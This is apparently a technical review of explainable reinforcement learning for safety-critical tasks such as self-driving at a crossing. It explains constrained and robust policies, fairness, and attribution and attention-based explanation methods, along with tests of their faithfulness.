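# Explainable reinforcement learning in safety-critical tasks: how interpretability, robustness and fairness trade off

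## Reinforcement learning, explanation, robustness and fairness: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in a sequence of situations. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that increase the total reward. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Researchers have used reinforcement learning for games, robots, driving and choosing medical treatments. In most of this work a neural network picks the actions, and reading the network's weights reveals almost nothing about why it picked one action over another. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these choices.

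The need is greatest in safety-critical tasks, where a single wrong action can injure someone or cause irreversible damage. People who oversee such tasks also want to know whether the agent stays safe when conditions change, and whether it puts some people at more risk than others. A component that engineers add for one of these aims can help or hurt the others, and telling which requires a precise definition of each aim. The definitions all use the example of a self-driving car approaching a crossing without traffic lights, where people on foot, on bicycles and in wheelchairs may want to cross.

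### The decision process

Time runs in steps of, say, one second. At each step the agent receives a state $s$, which consists of the car's speed, its distance from the crossing and the positions of nearby people. It then chooses an action $a$, such as braking or holding speed. The next state $s'$ is random, because a pedestrian may step out or wait, and it occurs with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The agent also collects a reward $r(s,a)$. In this example, the car earns 14 points for clearing the crossing and loses 1 point for every second it spends there. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

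The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses. It may fix one action for each state, or it may be random and give each action a probability. Training aims at a high return, the discounted sum of rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Over a few seconds at a crossing, we can set $\gamma$ to 1. A car that rolls through in 4 seconds then has a return of $14 - 4 = 10$, while a car that stops first and needs 8 seconds has a return of $14 - 8 = 6$.

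Many methods also estimate an action value, or Q-value, which Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define as the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

Suppose that, twenty metres out, holding speed has an action value of 10 and braking has an action value of 6. An agent that ranks actions by these values holds its speed. The values don't reflect whether a pedestrian had to jump back, because the reward function doesn't include it.

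### Putting a limit on harm

One remedy is to subtract points for frightened pedestrians, but then someone has to say how many points. The constrained decision process keeps harm in a separate account. Alongside the reward it has a cost $c(s,a)$. Let the cost be 1 whenever somebody must brake hard or jump clear because of the car (call this a conflict) and 0 otherwise. Write $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0]$ for the return that a policy can expect from the start, and $C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots]$ for the cost it can expect, added up in the same way. The designer sets a limit $d$, and the agent has to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within the limit:

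$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning. But *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that in practice many tasks cap the undiscounted sum of costs per episode, so a limit is meaningful only if one knows how the costs are added up.

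If rolling through causes an average of 0.03 conflicts per crossing, stopping causes 0.01, and the limit is 0.02, then a car that always rolls through breaks the limit, while one that always stops stays within it and earns a return of 6. A car that tosses a fair coin at each crossing averages exactly 0.02 conflicts and a return of 8, so the best permitted policy is a random one. Eitan Altman's 1999 work, which Kushwaha and colleagues summarise, established that a finite problem of this kind has a best policy that stays the same over time but may have to randomise.

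Learning algorithms often look for such a policy by giving cost a weight $\lambda$ and maximising $r - \lambda c$. They raise $\lambda$ while conflicts exceed the limit and lower it when there are fewer than the limit allows. In the example, rolling is then worth $10 - 0.03\lambda$ and stopping $6 - 0.01\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 200$. The car always rolls below that weight and always stops above it. At exactly 200, rolling, stopping and every mixture of the two are worth the same, so no fixed weight singles out the coin toss. Kushwaha and colleagues warn more generally that adding reward and cost together with fixed weights takes tuning and does not guarantee that the agent respects the limit.

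The limit in the formula also holds only on average, so an agent can satisfy it and still hit someone on a particular run. A stricter constraint can cap the probability of ever entering a failure state, or the expected loss in the worst few per cent of cases. It can also require a condition to hold at every step, such as a car keeping a fixed minimum distance from people or a drug dose staying below a maximum. Learning alone is a poor way to meet every-step conditions, so engineers usually enforce them from outside the policy, for instance with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions.

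### Why sequences are hard to explain

Tools that score the input features of an image classifier also run on a reinforcement learning policy, since both are networks that turn an input into an output, but they miss some of the reasons for an agent's actions. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) make both points in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent in a grid world must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. It moves right because it picked up the blue key some steps earlier and the blue lock lies to the right, so part of the cause is in the past and part in the future. The agent also crosses squares of ice that carry a small chance of a large penalty. It does this because it puts speed above safety, which no feature of the current square reveals.

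The same problem arises with the car. Suppose it brakes sixty metres before the crossing with nobody in view, because a parked van hides the kerb. A map of the important pixels may well highlight the van, but it will not show that the benefit of braking comes four seconds later, if a child runs out. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, similarly criticises SHAP and LIME, two common methods for scoring inputs, for capturing long-term dependencies poorly.

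Random policies add another difficulty. If the car stopped yesterday but rolled through today in what looked like the same situation, the only reason may be that the policy chose differently at random. We can explain why the policy gives each action a probability of one half, but beyond that we can't explain why the car stopped on a particular occasion.

An agent's actions also affect its future data, and the data shift as the policy changes during training (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A car that has learned to slow down early, for example, is almost never at the kerb doing 50 km/h. An explanation method that changes the speed reading therefore tests the network in states where it has had little or no training, and the result may reveal little about ordinary driving.

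### Readable policies, post hoc explanations and faithfulness

There are two broad ways to get an explanation. One is to use an interpretable policy, which a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree with the rule "if somebody is within two metres of the kerb and the speed is above 20 km/h, brake". The other is a post hoc explanation, which leaves the network as it is and uses a separate method to explain its decisions after training. A decision tree can be used in either way. If engineers train a tree to imitate the network and then let the tree drive, the tree is an interpretable policy. If the network goes on driving and the tree only explains its decisions, the tree is a post hoc explanation, and it can be wrong about the network.

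Recent surveys classify the field more finely, but in different ways. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by what they single out: features of the input, critical moments in a run, influential training data, or the structure of the model. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts them by what they explain and how. A method may explain the whole policy (how does this car behave at crossings?), a sequence (what happened in those eight seconds?) or one action (why did it brake here?). He counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences, and suspects that the gap comes from the habits of researchers who explain classifiers. If so, the field has worked least on sequences, the feature that sets reinforcement learning apart. Saulières reports that only 55 of 238 papers tested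 their explanations in a study with users.

User studies would not be enough, though, because an explanation can convince people and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They were writing about language processing, but the distinction also applies to reinforcement learning. Suppose a car brakes because of a shadow on the road, and the explanation highlights a pedestrian standing near it. The car will fail to brake on an overcast day, when there is no shadow, and engineers who found the explanation convincing will have a harder time discovering this than if they had been given no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a persuasive explanation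 of a reoffending prediction, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

The usual test of faithfulness, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, is to remove whatever the explanation identifies as critical and check whether performance drops, then remove the rest and check whether performance holds up. StateMask builds this test into the explanation. It trains a second network that makes the agent act at random at chosen moments while keeping the final reward as intact as possible, and the moments when random action does no harm count as unimportant. These measures are still indirect, because nobody can observe the decision process itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

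### Robust policies and stable explanations

"Robust" has two meanings when applied to a policy and a third when applied to an explanation. A policy is robust to disturbed inputs if it keeps acting safely and well when the environment is unchanged but the policy receives a corrupted state, for example because of rain on the camera lens or a sticker designed to fool the camera. A policy is robust to changed dynamics if it copes when $P$ itself changes. On a wet road, for example, the brakes take longer to stop the car even if every sensor reads correctly, so filtering out sensor noise doesn't help.

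A common way to formalise the wet-road case is to let the dynamics range over a set $U$ of possibilities and train for the worst of them, $\max_\pi \min_{P \in U} J_P(\pi)$, where $J_P(\pi)$ is the expected return under dynamics $P$. Kushwaha and colleagues remark that this shares techniques with constrained learning but addresses uncertainty instead of an explicit limit. A car that keeps to 0.02 conflicts on dry asphalt is not guaranteed to do so on ice.

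An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the action stays the same. A robust policy can have unstable explanations. For example, a car may brake in every one of a hundred slightly different camera frames while the highlighted region jumps between the pedestrian and the van. Stability also has little value unless the explanation is faithful to the network. A method that highlights the centre of the image whatever the network does is perfectly stable but useless for understanding the policy.

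### Fair to whom, and in what

Group fairness compares statistics between groups. For example, it might require that the share of waiting people the car yields to differ by no more than five percentage points between two groups. A car that yields to 90 per cent of people on foot and 88 per cent of people in wheelchairs meets this requirement.

Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in every relevant respect be treated alike. A car could yield to 90 per cent of pedestrians in each group and still violate this requirement, if coat colour determined which pedestrians it failed to yield to. The hard part is agreeing on which differences are relevant, such as whether walking speed is.

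Equal rates of yielding can also leave people with unequal chances of getting hurt, because someone who takes twice as long to cross spends twice as long in front of traffic. Some of the car's other choices don't involve yielding. By moving half a metre away from a cyclist, for example, it may shift risk from the cyclist to its own passengers or to an oncoming driver. Designers of ethical layers, components that apply moral rules or penalties to an agent's choices, have to address directly how the agent distributes physical risk.

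The constrained formula includes none of this unless someone adds it. An average of 0.02 conflicts per crossing can mean 0.01 for 90% of people and 0.11 for the other 10%.

### What counts as a trade-off

Suppose engineers have three policies for the crossing.

| Policy | Average time | Conflicts per 1,000 crossings | Readable by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that rolls through | 4 s | 30 | no |
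| Network that stops first | 8 s | 10 | no |
| Small decision tree | 9 s | 20 | yes |

The stopping network beats the tree on both time and conflicts, so nobody who cares only about those two measures would choose the tree. Choosing between the two networks involves a trade-off, since each is better on one measure. Both networks lie on the Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Setting a limit on conflicts amounts to picking a point on the front. If the limit is 10 conflicts per thousand, only the stopping network meets it.

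Adding readability as a third objective puts the tree on the front, because it is the only policy a person can read. The tree takes a second longer than the stopping network and causes ten more conflicts, but readability may not be the cause. Suppose a better training method produces a tree that takes 8 seconds and causes 10 conflicts. This tree would match the stopping network and also be readable, so it would replace both the network and the old tree on the front. The gap would then have been a flaw of the old tree, not the result of a conflict between readability and safety at that speed.

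Other conflicts follow from the definitions, and no cleverness removes them. A limit on cost shrinks the set of permitted policies, and the maximum over a smaller set cannot be higher than the maximum over a larger one. In the earlier example the limit of 0.02 brought the best return down from 10 to 8, and no learning algorithm can win those two points back while the crossing, the rewards and the limit stay as they are. (Better sensors might, but they would change the decision process.)

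Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the choice between building an agent to be interpretable and adding explanations later should not rest on an assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. He cites a conjecture by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues that opaque models are generally unnecessary, because a well-designed interpretable model usually does as well. He adds that a deep reinforcement learner, unlike most other systems, may contain several models that work together, so making one of them interpretable can affect the outcome through the others. The conjecture may or may not hold for driving. If one tree performs worse than one network in an experiment, it would still take a proof, or a serious search through better trees, to show that no tree could match the network.

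## Attributing an action to its inputs

A post hoc explanation of a single action is often an attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the choice. When the inputs are pixels, researchers draw the scores as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map. Attribution methods define contribution in different ways, so two of them can give different explanations for the same action.

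### Working backwards through the network

Gradient saliency is the simplest method. Let $h(s)$ be the network's score for the chosen action in state $s$, such as the probability of braking. The method scores input $i$ by the derivative $\partial h/\partial s_i$, the rate at which $h$ changes with that input. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, so producing a saliency map takes little more computation than choosing an action.

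A gradient map can mislead when the decision is clear-cut. Suppose the probability of braking depends on the distance $d$ to an obstacle, in metres, as $h = 1/(1+e^{(d-20)/2})$. At 20 metres the probability is one half and falls at a rate of 0.125 per metre. At 5 metres it is above 0.999 and falls at less than 0.0003 per metre. A gradient map at 5 metres would therefore show distance as almost irrelevant, even though the car is braking because of it.

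Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (s_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h}{\partial s_i}\big(b + \alpha(s-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 60 metres, the distance of 5 metres now scores 0.999, nearly all of the probability. But somebody has to choose the baseline. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) used zeros in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but conceded that an all-zero input, which is a black picture for an image classifier, means little in a game. In the car example, a baseline distance of zero would represent a collision.

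Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, but it passes on shares instead of slopes. It starts with the score of the chosen action and distributes it layer by layer, giving each unit relevance in proportion to what that unit contributed to the layer above:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$, and $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$. If a unit has relevance 9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 3. The rule therefore distributes the full score even when a decision is confident. The fraction becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so practitioners use several modified versions of the rule. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses relevance propagation as its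 main saliency method.

### Covering part of the input

Perturbation methods don't need access to the network's internals. Occlusion blanks out one patch of the input, runs the network again and records how far the score of the chosen action drops. SARFA, a more selective method that Puri and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning in 2020, gives a patch a high score only if covering it lowers the probability of the chosen action and barely changes the relative probabilities of the other actions.

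The difference matters because an action value combines how good the situation is with how much better one action is than another. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the on-screen score, which is a good sign of how the game is going, while the other methods they tried regularly did.

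### Shapley values

Covering inputs one at a time can miss causes that back each other up. If a car brakes whenever an obstacle is close or closing fast, and this one is both, then hiding either fact changes nothing and both score zero. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of inputs. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. With $F$ the set of features and $v(C)$ the network's output when only the features in $C$ are known, feature $i$ scores

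$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average amount it adds to the output when the features arrive one by one in random order. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote and none can do so alone, so each scores one third. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions, stated here for players in a game, which correspond to the features. The scores add up to the total change in output. Two players who always add the same amount as each other get equal scores. A player who never adds anything scores zero. If two games are combined in a weighted sum, the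 scores combine with the same weights.

Now suppose a car brakes only if an obstacle is both close and closing fast, and both conditions hold. Let $v$ be 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it doesn't, with unknown features treated as absent. "Close" adds 0 if it arrives first, because the car does not yet brake, and 1 if it arrives second. Averaging over the two orders gives it a score of 0.5, and by symmetry "closing fast" scores the same. If the car instead brakes when at least one condition holds, "close" adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so both features again score 0.5.

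| Braking rule | Score of each feature | Drop in $v$ if one feature is removed | Drop in $v$ if only one is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| close AND closing fast | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| close OR closing fast | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A car that brakes only when an obstacle is close and the gap is closing fast will creep into a child standing just in front of the bumper, because the gap is closing slowly. A car that brakes when either condition holds will stop for the child, but it may also brake hard for things far ahead and get hit from behind. An engineer who sees only an attribution of 0.5 to "close" and 0.5 to "closing fast" can't tell which rule the car follows.

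The exact tie depends on how we fill in unknown features. Beechey and colleagues describe the common alternative of averaging over the values an unknown feature might take. If each condition independently holds half the time, the scores become 0.375 each under AND and 0.125 each under OR, so they are no longer tied. But hazards are rare, and if each condition holds in one state in a hundred, the scores are 0.49995 and 0.49005, which are almost identical.

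Attributions also differ in which output they explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish behaviour (the probability of an action), outcome (the return the agent actually collects) and prediction (the agent's estimate of that return), and they argue that earlier Shapley methods never explained outcomes. To score outcomes, they hide features from the policy in the state under study, let it act normally in all other states and measure the expected return. If a car brakes for a shadow, the shadow has a high behaviour score but a negative outcome score, because stopping wastes time.

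### Counterfactual states and named rewards

A counterfactual explanation has the form "the car would not have braked if the obstacle had been ten metres further away". Saulières defines it by the part of the input that must change for the output to change. One usually looks for the smallest such change:

$$\min_{s'}\ d(s,s') \quad\text{such that}\quad \pi(s')\neq\pi(s)$$

where $d$ now measures how far apart two states are. This separates the two braking rules at once. The AND car would not have braked if the obstacle had been further away, or if it had been closing slowly. The OR car would not have braked only if both had been true.

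The search is trivial with two features but harder with camera images, because the smallest change that flips a network's decision may be noise that no one can see. In 2019, Olson and colleagues trained a generative network to produce Atari frames in which the agent acts differently. People also have to choose the measure $d$, which means deciding, for example, whether moving the pedestrian one metre is a larger change than making the road wet.

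Reward decomposition explains an action by what it is expected to achieve. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2019. If the reward is a sum of named parts, $r = r_{\text{speed}} + r_{\text{safety}}$, then the action value splits in the same way:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi_{\text{speed}}(s,a) + Q^\pi_{\text{safety}}(s,a)$$

Take the crossing again, with its average of 0.03 conflicts for rolling through and 0.01 for stopping, and let each conflict cost 300 points.

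| Action | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll through | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| Stop first | 6 | −3 | 3 |

Stopping has the higher action value because it gains 6 points on safety and loses only 4 on speed. A saliency map does not show this trade-off. The parts add up exactly to the action value as long as they are all calculated for the same future policy. If engineers trained a separate agent for each part, as if it would later act for that part alone, the sum would no longer equal the action value.

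The table does not show which pedestrian the safety figure refers to. If engineers estimate the parts after training a network that never computed them, the table describes the action's consequences and may not reflect how the network chose the action.

### Testing attributions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Shapley values add up to the total change in output by construction, so they pass any check of that sum. More informative tests change something and measure what the agent does. The last two columns of the braking table are small versions of the removal tests described earlier, which the same taxonomy calls comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The two rules have identical scores but opposite test results, so a failed removal test may mean that the attribution is wrong or that the policy has a second reason to act.

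In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested attributions by editing the scene. They first surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar, using editable versions of the games.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, tunnel included, the brightness weakened for shifts in one direction and grew for shifts in the other, instead of simply moving with the tunnel. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Freezing the score,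 counting it down, resetting it or replacing it with random numbers reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, yet the brightness hardly changed. The map correctly marked the score as important but did not show how it mattered. Enemies near the player also seemed brighter than distant ones, but the researchers measured almost no relation between distance and brightness.

One study concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. Its experiments covered one kind of agent on two games, which is too little to estimate how often interpretations of these maps fail, but they show that a convincing interpretation can be wrong.

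Huber and colleagues then systematically compared five perturbation methods on four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. They started from a fully obscured screen, uncovered pixels 84 at a time, beginning with those a map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned. They avoided the reverse test, removing pixels, because it resembles how perturbation methods build their maps. No method did consistently well. On Pac-Man, occlusion maps averaged 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, against 0.53 for random maps. When the hidden pixels were random noise instead, occlusion maps averaged 0.54, and random maps did better at 0.85. Scores varied widely across states, but the results show fairly clearly that a map made by blacking out pixels mostly measures sensitivity to black pixels.

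Huber and colleagues also replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, since a faithful saliency map should then change completely. For most of the methods, the maps did change as expected. Maps from Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for Atari agents, barely changed when the output layer was randomized. They largely fixed this by measuring only the change in the network's output for the chosen action.

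Chen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the agent's action from the attribution. Each feature, such as a piece of food in Pac-Man, counts as a vote for the action to which it contributes most. Only features within the agent's reach are counted, and the agreement score is the share of states in which the action with the most votes matches the agent's action. Occlusion gave the best agreement in most cases. On image-based Pac-Man, the reconstruction also did better than an earlier one based on attention weights, which are learned inside the network. But someone who knows the game has to define "within reach". A correct vote is also weak evidence, because in the braking example both features count as votes to brake under either rule.

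The newest test results are also mixed. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined policies for vehicle routing. Altering only the highest-scoring location changed the policy's choice in 47 to 52 per cent of steps, compared with 12 to 27 per cent in networks with random weights, so the scores do carry information about the policy. But three methods (gradients, integrated gradients and the related DeepLIFT) performed almost equally well on this test while highlighting different families of features. A good test result therefore does not single out one explanation.

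All these tests cover one decision at a time. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) instead reruns a robot's whole task from the same starting point, either without the top-ranked inputs or with only those inputs. Its ranking predicted success and failure better than a ranking by immediate change in the action, which makes sense if some inputs matter only later in the task. Removing the top inputs greatly reduced performance (0.810 on the paper's summary measure), while keeping only those inputs restored little of it (0.104). This pattern looks like the AND row of the table on a larger scale.

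### Explaining a controller while it runs

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies attribution to a controller for industrial compressed air. It combines gradients with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and uses SHAP at three levels. Averages over many cases show which inputs matter overall, such as the pressure or the forecast. Scatter plots show how each input's contribution varies with its value, so engineers can check whether the relationship makes physical sense. A chart for a single decision adds up the contributions one by one, which helps with debugging unusual cases. The scatter plots are probably the most useful for safety, because an engineer can investigate a contribution that moves the wrong way as pressure rises. However, a curve that makes physical sense is only plausible, and testing whether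 it is faithful to the controller would require changing the pressure and observing how the controller responds.

Engineers have time for this kind of analysis, but an operator who has to decide whether to trust an action before it takes effect does not. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) stress in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* that explanations must arrive promptly when an agent decides at every time step. This is demanding in power grid emergencies, where a controller may have to cut off some customers to prevent a blackout, and the policy in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) needs only milliseconds to choose. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), who include engineers at a Chinese grid company, argue in *Data-driven active corrective control in power systems* that the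 opacity of such policies makes them less reliable in practice.

Huber and colleagues allowed their methods up to three seconds per saliency map, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 42 metres. Newer hardware would be faster, but perturbation methods have to run the network once for every altered input, and altering each pixel of an 84 × 84 screen separately takes 7,056 runs. Exact Shapley values take far more computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, reaching about 69 billion for 36 features.

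Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to output the scores in a single forward pass. Training took about 1.9 million updates for a code-breaking game with 36 features, split between a network that estimates $v(C)$ and the second network, which turns those estimates into scores. On a version with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to compute the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. No one can compute the exact values for the 36-feature version. Its training loss shows that the second network has learned to match the first, but the first network's estimates may be wrong.

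The scores can also become outdated while an agent is still learning. In the small game, Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks alongside the policy. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error jumped whenever the policy improved sharply. Keeping the error fairly low took ten or more.

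## Attention inside the policy

A post hoc attribution takes extra computation and may be wrong about the network. Some policies contain an attention mechanism, which already computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each input element every time the policy chooses an action, and passes the weighted sum to the next layer. The weights add up to 1, so they appear to show how much each element mattered.

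### From scores to a weighted sum

Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, built such a mechanism for a simulated car at a crossing. A small network first turns each vehicle's position, speed and heading into a list of numbers, using the same network for every vehicle. From the car's own list the mechanism computes a query $q$. From each vehicle's list it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The better a key matches the query, the higher that vehicle's score $z_i$:

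$$z_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing as the dimension increases. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$. The output $o$ then goes to later layers, which compute the action values. A network can run several of these mechanisms, called heads, side by side. Training adjusts the queries, keys and values to increase the car's reward, without considering whether the weights make a good explanation.

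Suppose three road users near the crossing have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Let each value be a single number that states how strongly that user pushes the output towards braking. (In a real network the values are vectors.)

| Road user | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Change in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist riding away | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 | +0.51 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | 1 | 0.245 | 1.0 | 0.245 | −0.21 |
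| Wheelchair user further back | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.045 | −0.01 |

The output is 0.356. The cyclist has by far the largest weight, but the pedestrian contributes more than two thirds of the output. Someone who reads only the weights would conclude that the car is braking for the cyclist.

The last column shows that if we remove the cyclist, and the other two weights rise so that they add up to 1 again, the output jumps to 0.866. The cyclist therefore has a large effect, which is to lower the output. In general, removing road user $i$ changes the output by $\alpha_i(o - v_i)/(1-\alpha_i)$, so even a road user with a large weight makes no difference if its value equals the output. We can't tell from the weight alone whether a road user made the car more or less likely to brake.

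In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found the same gap between weight and contribution in BERT, a language model. BERT gives large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages. But when Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, the contributions of these tokens were small. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. One interpretation is that BERT puts weight on the separator when there is no useful information to add from other tokens. A driving network could likewise put weight on a harmless vehicle.

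### A varying number of vehicles

Designers of driving and air-traffic agents use attention mainly because the number of vehicles nearby keeps changing, while an ordinary network needs an input of fixed size. A list with empty slots has a fixed size, but the input changes when the same vehicles are listed in another order, and fourteen vehicles can be listed in about 87 billion orders. A grid laid over the road removes the dependence on order, but a fine grid makes the input large and a coarse one makes positions inaccurate. Attention combines the vehicles into a weighted sum, which has the same size for three vehicles as for fifteen and does not depend on their order.

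Leurent and Mercat compared the three designs on a four-way crossing, with networks of about 30,000 parameters each and 120 training runs per design. The car earned 1 point for driving at top speed and lost 5 for a collision. The list agent learned to accelerate and often crashed. The grid agent learned to brake but waited until the crossing was completely clear. The attention agent slowed down, then used gaps in the traffic, and collected clearly more reward than the other two. At this crossing, the component that produced the readable weights also improved performance.

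Leurent and Mercat displayed the weights as lines from the car to every other vehicle, with thicker lines for larger weights. One attention head tracked vehicles from the left, and the other tracked those in front and to the right. In one scene, the weight on an approaching vehicle dropped as soon as the vehicle began to turn away, and the car started accelerating. A careful driver would do the same, but this interpretation of the weights is based on a few pictures, the same kind of evidence that misled people about saliency maps in Breakout.

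Early learned controllers for air traffic took padded lists as input, so a network built for ten aircraft could not handle an eleventh. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) removed that limit with an attention network. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) likewise condensed the surrounding traffic into a fixed-length vector. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, used a transformer, a network built from layers of attention, to tell each aircraft to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Of the versions they tried, with one, two and three layers, the single-layer version did best, with almost no near mid-air collisions. It also beat an earlier design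 based purely on attention.

Aziz and Wei chose their design so that it would work in unfamiliar airspace, but in this case the safer network was also easier to interpret. In a single layer, each weight applies to one other aircraft. In a deeper network, the first layer adds information about the other aircraft to each aircraft's entry, so a weight in the second layer applies to information about several aircraft.

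### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers working on language models disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that weights that faithfully explain an output should agree with other measures of importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the output.

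Attention weights did poorly in both of Jain and Wallace's tests. In recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. Jain and Wallace then searched for alternative weights that left the output unchanged. For one scathing film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", yet the model's prediction stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative.

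The crossing example shows how easy such a search can be. Weights of 0.359 for the cyclist, 0 for the pedestrian and 0.641 for the wheelchair user also give an output of 0.356, even though the pedestrian contributed most under the original weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on correlation convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without requiring that the network could compute them. The trained car in our example can't produce weights of 0.359, 0 and 0.641 in this scene, because its queries and keys give scores of 2, 1 and 0. A fair comparison would be another trained network that reaches the same outputs across all scenes with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train such networks and sometimes succeeded, but the resulting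 attention weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had chosen. They also argued that people use attention as *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.

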